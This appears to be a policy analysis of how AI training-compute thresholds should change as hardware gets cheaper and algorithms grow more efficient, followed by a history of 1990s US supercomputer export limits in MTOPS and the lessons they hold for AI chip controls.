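As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed training threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods let smaller runs produce equally capable models, which is a reason to lower it. Both changes are happening at once, so a threshold adjusted for only one becomes increasingly unsuited to the other.

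### One threshold, two directions

A legislature could keep constant either the cost of reaching the threshold or the ability of the models that reach it:

cost-constant threshold = starting value × 2^(t / h)

ability-constant threshold = starting value ÷ 2^(t / a)

Here t is the number of years since the start, h is the time in which FLOP per dollar doubles, and a is the time in which the compute needed for a given ability halves. For illustration, if h is 2.3 years and a is 8 months, then after three years the cost-constant threshold is about 2.5 times higher and the ability-constant threshold about 23 times lower. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first rises to 2.5 × 10^26 and the second falls to 4.4 × 10^24, a 56-fold gap.

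The gap is also the factor by which the ability has become cheaper. If the original run cost $100 million, a developer could match the result three years later for about $1.8 million. A law that tracked cost would miss everyone who spent between $1.8 million and $100 million on such a model, while one that tracked ability would cover them all, including some start-ups and universities, and regulators would need enough staff to oversee them. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible regulatory dilemma.

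The illustrative rates are lower than most recent estimates. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year (range 36% to 66%). Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given ability requires, has improved much faster, though nobody knows how much faster. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and co-authors, using data from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a sixfold annual fall. In February 2026, Ho raised his best guess to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

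The highest and lowest estimates measure somewhat different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, projects that algorithmic efficiency will improve about 20-fold over the following year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. The next table applies each rate for three years to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

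| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Range | Ability-constant threshold after three years, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | Not given | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
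| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Under Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress and the current hardware trend, a threshold that holds cost constant and one that holds ability constant would differ by a factor of about 3,300 after three years. The low ends of both ranges give a factor of 20, and the high ends give 570,000. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the estimates of algorithmic progress. A legislature could write the hardware trend into a formula with tolerable error, but an index of algorithmic efficiency could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

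### Where the estimates come from

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute in this way:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The value k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give the sixfold figure. Measuring k requires families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and there was enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implies a fourfold yearly improvement and another 20-fold. The central estimate therefore depends heavily on a dozen models from one company.

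MIRI's method looks simpler. For each level of ability, MIRI finds the models that reached it with the least compute and draws a line through them over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgment. But each line passes through only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that this kind of method occasionally produces absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold.

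MIRI's figure describes what it calls catch-up progress, in which developers reach an ability that somebody else has already shown. That is the more relevant quantity for a threshold meant to mark a constant danger, because the regulator is concerned with the least compute anyone needs to reproduce a dangerous ability. Gundlach's figure is less suitable because it excludes gains from better data. Cleaner data can let a developer reach the same ability below the threshold, just as a better algorithm can, and Ho thinks data may account for most of the improvement.

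Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and co-authors, attributes 88% of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer and later training models on more data relative to their size. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

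If this pattern holds, much of the apparently steady algorithmic progress came from larger training runs, and developers whose runs stay small benefit less from it. A regulator who lowered the threshold at the measured rate would then lower it too far. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation from them reaches only 10^23, a hundredth of the European threshold. The results are a good reason to distrust the fast estimates of progress, but they give only weak support for any particular slower estimate.

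Even slow algorithmic progress would eventually cause problems for compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower a threshold once a smaller run can produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and that compute rules would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were enough. A card that sustained 100 trillion operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if the card never improved, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within its reach in 4.5 years at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, in a little over 9 years at threefold and in 22 years at Gundlach's rate.

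### How many models the fixed numbers catch

The two main training thresholds have stayed at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP while the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI has identified 33 models it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. The next table sorts them by release date and adds projected totals for later years from Kumar and Manning and from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

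| Date | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 | Epoch AI's list |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 0 | Epoch AI's list |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI's list |
| End of 2026 | about 77 | about 24 | Kumar and Manning's median |
| Start of 2027 | Not given | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI's projection |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
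| Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI's projection |

The historical counts are uncertain because many developers keep their compute secret. Epoch AI estimated some totals from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. It also named 22 other models that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but might have used more. Of the two models counted above 10^26 FLOP, only xAI's Grok-3 has a firm estimate, at 4.6 × 10^26. The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, could have used as little as 5 × 10^25.

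The number of companies has grown much more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The number of developers is close to what some drafters of Europe's code of practice for these models expected. They wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties for systemic risk. The usual complaint that 10^25 FLOP has become hopelessly broad was therefore premature in mid-2025, at least for a regulator that supervises companies rather than individual models.

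The European threshold is harder to defend now. Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that in April 2026 tens more models were about to cross it, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had wanted a higher number since at least summer 2025, to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk.

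The thresholds catch more models, but they also miss some capable ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o4-mini scores 2.47 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 2.09, and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26 at a moderate reasoning setting. A European regulator who relied on compute alone would have examined the two lower-scoring models and missed o4-mini. These benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning, where o4-mini does best, so the ranking might differ for other dangerous abilities. Even a leading model can take less compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model.

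### What a FLOP total leaves out

Officials could deal with better pre-training alone by revising the number, but Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that a change in how developers use compute is the larger problem. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute. The article describes three ways a simple compute total has since become less informative.

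Operations differ in how much ability they add to a model. In reasoning training, a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, but the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar result for R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

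Developers then scaled up reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training catches up with it in roughly five months. Growth that fast cannot continue for long, because reasoning training soon takes up most of the budget and can then grow only as fast as the total budget. But it does undermine Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count pre-training alone, which they made partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

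Adding reasoning training to the total still counts every operation equally. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 8 × 10^24 of reasoning training has a total of 8.8 × 10^25, below California's threshold. If regulators gave reasoning operations ten times the weight, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The weight of ten is only illustrative. Nobody has a reliable figure, because the benefit of reasoning training depends on the quality of the underlying model and probably changes with scale.

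The second problem is compute that developers spend outside the model's own training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its outputs for the student took 10^24, and the student's own run took 5 × 10^24. The student's total could then be any of these:

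- 5 × 10^24 FLOP, if the regulator counts only the student's run;
- 6 × 10^24, with the teacher's outputs included;
- 2.6 × 10^25, if ten students each bear a tenth of the teacher's training;
- about 2.1 × 10^26, if the student bears all of it.

A distilled model could fall below both the European and Californian thresholds, between them or above both, depending on how much of its teacher's training compute regulators count. Counting all of it would bring a great many small models under the law. Counting none of it is less dangerous than it seems when the law already covers the teacher, because a student model rarely surpasses its teacher and the regulator will have seen tests of the stronger model. Leaving it out matters more when the teacher belongs to another company or comes from a country without such rules.

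Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generate. Generating this data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU includes this compute in its total, but President Biden's 2023 order left it out. Neither clearly covers everything that developers now automate, such as the practice tasks and marking schemes that models generated for the Chinese model Kimi K2.

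The third problem is that a model can do more after release if it has tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, or if it uses more inference compute for each answer. A model with one trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP and an agent that works through 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The agent may solve a problem that the model cannot solve in 1,000 tokens, although the training compute is identical. The next table lists what a more complete count would have to include.

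| Use of compute | What regulators would count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | The practice attempts and the updates based on them, perhaps with extra weight | No agreed weight |
| Distillation | The student's run, the teacher's outputs and a share of the teacher's training | Dividing one teacher among many students |
| Synthetic data | Writing, filtering and grading the data, including text the developer discards | Another company may have done the computing |
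| Reward models, which score practice attempts | Training them and running them | One may serve several models |
| Inference and tools | The most computing a user can apply to one task | Developers can't foresee every use |

The first four rows could go into a single total, though this would cause more disputes about accounting. Inference does not belong in that total, because it depends on the user and has no final amount. A rule could instead require developers to test each model with the tools and the largest inference budget they intend to sell, but these tests would quickly become outdated. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so an individual might soon be able to afford a budget that only a large company could afford at the time of testing.

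Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful as a first filter, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on computing. This reasoning supports a threshold that moves with the frontier, but it gives much weaker support to a legislature that wants a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to mark the same level of danger every year.

### Access, performance and society's defences

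Falling compute requirements affect large and small developers differently. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given ability, from a performance effect, in which each developer gets more ability from the same budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example that illustrates both. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. Ten times as many chip owners might be able to train it, which is the access effect, and a developer who still has 10,000 can train a much better model, which is the performance effect.

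Because of the performance effect, the largest investors usually discover new abilities first, and the access effect then spreads those abilities to everyone else. Regulators can use a threshold that rises with the frontier to monitor for new abilities, or one that falls with algorithmic progress to try to track their spread, though tracking becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

The delay between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones gives society time to prepare. In cyber operations, that delay was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Software companies could use the closed models during that time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had comparable models without safeguards.

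Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If defences improve, a model with a given ability does less harm, so regulators can tolerate more ability:

risk-constant threshold = starting value × (gain in tolerable ability ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency)

Gains in algorithmic efficiency and in society's defences are both measured in compute. Suppose that over a year algorithms become ten times more efficient, and defences improve enough that models that would once have taken 20 times the threshold compute are no more dangerous than models at the threshold used to be. The threshold could then double, from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If better defences made up for only a factor of two, it would have to fall to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

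Nobody can measure the gain in tolerable ability directly, and the evidence so far is thin. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, a poll of individuals is weak evidence about attacks on companies or power grids, and the result could be due as much to Anthropic's safeguards as to stronger defences. Adaptation can also reverse if more people become willing to misuse the models. Its speed varies by field, since a software company can release a fix overnight, while a country may need years to stockpile vaccines.

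### Which purpose implies which direction

To supervise a roughly constant number of firms, a regulator has to raise the threshold faster than hardware gets cheaper, because training budgets are growing too. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which together with cheaper computing produces the fivefold yearly growth in compute. To keep pace with the largest runs, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years.

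Erben and colleagues favour this purpose. They would use the European threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Their proposed increase to 10^26 FLOP fits that aim for 2026, but on Kumar and Manning's forecast it would already cover more than 20 new models in 2027. Keeping the workload manageable also means exempting increasingly capable models. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model just under the raised threshold after three years would be as capable as one that would have needed 125,000 times the original compute limit.

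A regulator who wants to catch a constant level of ability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, though by less if society's defences also improve. Lowering it is right for a specific danger such as help with biological weapons, but works only while the required compute is still large enough to notice. Because algorithmic progress is uncertain, officials should base each new number on tests of actual small models rather than a formula. Cheaper chips only make the threshold unenforceable sooner.

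For an export limit meant to preserve a constant lead, the limit can rise as American chips improve, but the distance it has to keep depends on algorithms. Suppose both countries have the same number of chips and learn each other's training methods, and American chips are R times as fast. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the country with the slower chips can match today's best American model after

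lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g

A one-generation lag gives a ratio of about three. That is a one-year lead if efficiency triples annually, but less than six months if it improves tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a one-year lead would require a ratio of ten, slightly more than a two-generation lag has provided. The lead shrinks further if the buyer adds chips in the meantime. A rule that keeps China one chip generation behind can therefore hold the hardware gap steady while the lead in AI shrinks.

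## What happened when computer export limits followed the market, from 1992

In the 1990s, American officials had to decide how powerful a computer could be before companies needed a licence to sell it to countries such as China and Russia. They changed the limit by decision rather than by formula, but they came to set it just above the machines that manufacturers expected to sell next, so it worked much like an indexed threshold. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years.

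The export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, this score depended on a computer's design and the bit length of the numbers it processed, so an exporter could calculate it without running a program.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The first limit came from an agreement with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. The two governments had spent seven years controlling a list of about ten named machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, which the Commerce Department wrote into its rules in 1992. Much smaller machines soon reached it. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded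 it.

The next table shows how the limit changed for civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries. Most of the dates come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Date | Limit, MTOPS | Times the previous limit | Background to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | | Agreement with Japan |
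| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | The Clinton administration wanted 2,000 to promote exports; Japan accepted only 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | Stanford study of which computers officials could still control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | Faster mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | Industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer in early 2001 |
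| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | Clinton wanted to end the controls, but a 1998 law required them |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | Industry expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors |

(Dates from July 1999 onwards are those of the announcements. Military buyers faced a lower limit from January 1996, initially 2,000, until August 2000.)

Over the whole period the limit doubled about once a year, while processors improved more slowly. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said in September 1998 that chip performance doubled every 18 months, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). At that pace, a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1992 would have grown to about 17,000 by January 2002, less than a tenth of the actual limit. The fastest chips that manufacturers were making in the tens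 of thousands in August 1998 scored about 1,800 MTOPS, and an Itanium later scored 6,500. Chip performance rose 3.6-fold between the two, while the export limit rose 27-fold.

The limit rose faster than chip performance because officials based it on whole computers, and manufacturers were putting more processors in each one. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that officials chose a limit of 28,000 to clear a computer with eight processors. The 2002 limit cleared one with 32 processors, each about 1.8 times as fast. An index tied to Nvidia's best product could rise in the same way when the company puts more dies in a package.

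The limit also moved unevenly, staying at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rising five times in 30 months. Goodman and his co-authors had warned in 1995 that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure was intense, and they recommended a review at least every 12 months.

### A floor and a ceiling

The Stanford study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, is more useful today for its method than for its numbers. Goodman and colleagues argued that export controls on computers make sense only if an important military problem requires a powerful computer, a hostile country has the skill to work on that problem, and officials can keep that country from getting such a computer.

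The last condition sets a floor, a level of performance below which computers are so small, numerous and widely sold that no reasonable effort can keep track of them. The study based this judgment on a machine's power and size, the number sold, how many companies and dealers sold it, and how easily a user could upgrade it. It also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. The study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS by mid-1995, and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

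Military needs set the ceiling. It is the performance required by the least demanding important application above the floor, because a higher limit would allow the export of computers that could run it. The study found one group of research and design applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, starting at about 10,000, included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

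A sensible limit lies between the floor and the ceiling. In mid-1995, a limit of 6,000 MTOPS would have been high enough to enforce and low enough to protect the first group of applications. By 1997 the floor was expected to pass that group, which would raise the ceiling to 10,000. The floor was expected to pass that level too before 2000. Officials would then have to find important military uses above 16,000 MTOPS or accept that no limit could do any good.

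The authors suspected this point was approaching. They thought most American military applications already ran on computers whose export nobody could control, or would by 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, less than a quarter of the 1995 floor.

### What the auditors found in 1998

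GAO, the congressional audit agency, criticised both halves of this analysis in *Export Controls* (1998). It found no empirical evidence for the floor. The Stanford researchers had said that the cost of stopping computers from reaching hostile countries was no longer tolerable, but they had not estimated it. Their threshold for how many units officials could track ranged from 200 to several thousand.

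The ceiling was based on American military programmes, although the government had asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the computers. The study's principal author told the auditors that the government did not systematically collect the information needed for this, which the study had recommended gathering. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings to the Senate, accepted that the study could not have completed this part of its task without information that only the government could provide. The failure was therefore largely the government's, since it raised the limits without collecting that information.

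Officials also departed from the study when they set the lower limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the floor. They could not explain to the auditors how they had chosen that figure.

In June 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that powerful computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could make good use of computers of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. By the Stanford study's figures, that range was already below the lowest level at which exports could be controlled. If both findings were right, a limit low enough to keep useful computers from India and Pakistan would have been impossible to enforce.

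GAO and the Commerce Department then disagreed about what would make a control futile. GAO looked at foreign availability and concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign maker without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales, and the main foreign competitors were three Japanese companies and one German company, whose governments had similar controls.

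Reinsch told the Senate that this was the wrong test, because American computers were themselves hard to control. Companies sold thousands of them freely in Europe and Asia, many of the buyers' countries had no controls on re-export, and dealers offered used machines over the internet. He did not think the government could keep a well-funded weapons laboratory from secretly obtaining a computer much below 10,000 MTOPS. This argument about smuggling and resale could hold even if American companies supplied every powerful computer in the world. But GAO had asked for evidence, and Reinsch offered a judgment about enforcement. The auditors said that Commerce never produced the research it cited.

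### The duties Congress imposed

Congress had meanwhile learned that American computers had reached nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and China. GAO counted 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Congress responded in November 1997 by passing the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the same group as China and Russia. If the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress.

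That justification had to address whether foreign companies sold computers between the old and new levels, every potential military use of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

The six-month wait applied to the notification level but not to the licensing limit, so the licensing limit could rise first. In August 2000 it rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. An exporter selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese company that autumn needed no licence but still had to give notice and wait ten days. This gave other departments some protection against a hasty increase, with only a modest burden on the exporter. Congress shortened one of the act's notice periods to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase to 190,000 took effect 62 days after its announcement.

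Another part of the act required American officials to visit the site of every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS in these countries, a fixed limit that became outdated. By 2001, most new desktop computers scored between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Congress had by then tied the inspections to the adjustable notification level, but in January 2002 a Commerce official still reported a backlog of about 700 visits, including some for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

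The act also did not produce the analysis it required. In August 2000 the president's report to Congress mentioned 22 military uses of computers below the new limit. Two years earlier, a Stanford follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had listed 172. Of those, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase freed from control. Defense officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for their own review and had taken their information from three of the study's ten categories. The increase still took effect, because the act required a report but gave nobody the power to reject a poor one.

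### The Itanium forecast

The last and largest increase began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to raise the limit from 85,000 MTOPS. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. They warned that foreign competitors would capture that market if the limit stayed the same. President Bush's report to Congress that December named ten companies as makers of such servers.

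The auditors telephoned or wrote to all ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making such a powerful machine by May 2002. The others expected to introduce theirs in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for them. A market research firm found that no company had shipped any in the first quarter of 2002. Unisys's director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition.

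Checking the forecast would not have been difficult. Export rules already provided for a formal study of foreign availability, but Commerce officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials said they lacked the resources for one. Officials had met with industry and looked at the manufacturers' websites, which contained little about 32-processor Itanium servers.

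It was also doubtful that the new limit was urgent. In 2001 exporters filed only 16 licence applications worldwide for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year. Waiting another year for evidence would have cost American companies very little. The Stanford paper allowed time for a market to mature, and by that standard a server that first appeared in 2002 would not have justified the new limit until about 2004.

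Officials did not seriously assess the military consequences. The new limit released computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, which met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. An April 2001 Department of Energy report had found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what the administration thought it could control.

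The departments gave different replies:

- The Commerce Department insisted that it had made a thorough review with other agencies. It conceded that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but said that buyers could link smaller computers together, a trend that the 1998 act's criteria ignored.
- The State Department agreed that the analysis had several shortcomings. It maintained that they did not affect the main conclusion, because the government could no longer control powerful computers effectively. Weapons designers could use uncontrolled machines and wait slightly longer for their results.

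These replies have some merit. In February 2000 a government laboratory confirmed that people had linked ordinary computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS. If such systems improved as fast as Reinsch said chips did, they would have reached roughly 170,000 MTOPS by January 2002, close to the new limit. The administration might therefore have defended almost the same number without mentioning Itanium. But it would have had to show that these linked systems could do the military work in question, and its own experts disagreed about that.

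### Clusters and a poor measure

A buyer who could not get one computer of 70,000 MTOPS could connect many smaller ones, each well under the limit. GAO concluded in 2000 that this made the control on individual machines ineffective. The government laboratory at Livermore wrote that ignoring such clusters led to "a false sense of security". An Indian facility on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

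Clusters were easier to build than to run. Staff at another weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, pointed out that a user has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between machines, disks and archives. Manufacturers supplied software for this with finished supercomputers, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone systems and did not justify ending all controls. Two offices in the same department thought that countries such as China could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS.

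How much this difference mattered depended on the problem. Some problems divide into pieces that separate computers can solve with little communication, but others require processors to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between ordinary computers then waste much of their speed. MTOPS did not measure the speed of the connections or take account of the type of problem.

The score was also becoming a poor measure of single computers. It depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of the links inside the machine. In December 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts found that delivered performance could differ from the calculated score by a factor of two. Two computers with the same actual performance could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

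Officials knew this but could not switch to a better measure, because the 1998 act specified MTOPS. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told the auditors in 2002 that only Congress could replace it. The act had made the level adjustable but fixed the unit of measurement, which turned out to need changing just as much. The Mast amendment would repeat this mistake by freezing the definition of TPP.

None of the proposed replacements had general support. Counting processors would have required an agreed definition of a processor, which the industry did not have. Restricting fast network equipment would have targeted clusters more directly, but other countries sold similar equipment cheaply.

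### The allies stay at 28,000

The United States also set its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries that agreed on which goods with military uses to control. In December 2000, its members raised their common computer threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS to match the American figure. By January 2002, the American limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS while the Wassenaar threshold was still 28,000.

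A Japanese company would then need a licence to sell China a 100,000-MTOPS computer that an American company could ship without one. The European Union formally complained that Washington had not consulted its partners. State Department officials told GAO that this could make it harder to reach agreement on other exports. The Commerce Department replied that the official American threshold had not changed, since the new figure only exempted exports to certain countries from licensing. GAO answered that the practical effect was the same.

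Most of the allies wanted to remove computers from the list altogether, as the European Union had proposed in December 2001. The United States refused, partly because the 1998 act required it to keep using MTOPS, and urged them to adopt a limit of 190,000 instead. Since both sides wanted looser controls, the dispute was mainly about who would benefit while the rules differed. A similar dispute arose in 1993, when Japan protested against American plans to raise the limit to 2,000 and the two countries settled on 1,500.

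### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 BIS finally replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure the Wassenaar countries had agreed on. It adds up the processors' peak speeds on numbers of at least 64 bits, after multiplying each speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The difference reflects how much of its peak speed each type tends to deliver on scientific work. The first limit was a weighted speed of 0.75 trillion operations per second, which a computer without vector processors reached at an unweighted speed of 2.5 trillion.

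The Wassenaar countries then raised the limit in steps, to 70 by 2023. The limit grew 93-fold in about 17 years, doubling every 2.6 years. That is far slower than the yearly doubling of the MTOPS period, but fairly close to the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI finds for the 16-bit speed of AI chips.

But this measure became outdated in a different way, because AI developers stopped using 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and almost 15 times as many 16-bit ones. Its adjusted peak performance is about 20, or about 60 if it counts as a vector processor, so a single chip is below the limit of 70 either way. BIS therefore needed a different score, TPP, to control AI chips.

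### Which lessons apply to AI chips

AI chips may be easier to control than computers were, and the biggest difference is in who makes the parts. American companies dominated overseas sales of finished supercomputers in 1998, but that gave Washington limited power because buyers could assemble substitutes from ordinary processors, which factories around the world could make and shops sold in millions. AI chip controls apply to the processor itself, which far fewer companies can supply. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC makes them, and Huawei cannot yet replace them in China.

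But concentrated production doesn't prevent smuggling. Nvidia's customers buy millions of chips a year, far more than the few thousand units that officials could track, according to the Stanford study. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China are large, which suggests that Reinsch's argument about leakage still applies. Newer designs may be easier to track, since a rack of 72 linked processors is harder to hide and resell than a single board.

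The problem of clustering applies more directly to AI chips. In the 1990s, linking computers together was a way around the export limits. It is now the normal way to train an AI model, so a limit on each chip doesn't cap the total computing power a buyer can assemble. The caps on total sales in the January 2026 rule and the limit on rented capacity that followed in November address this gap. The 1990s computer controls had no equivalent of either.

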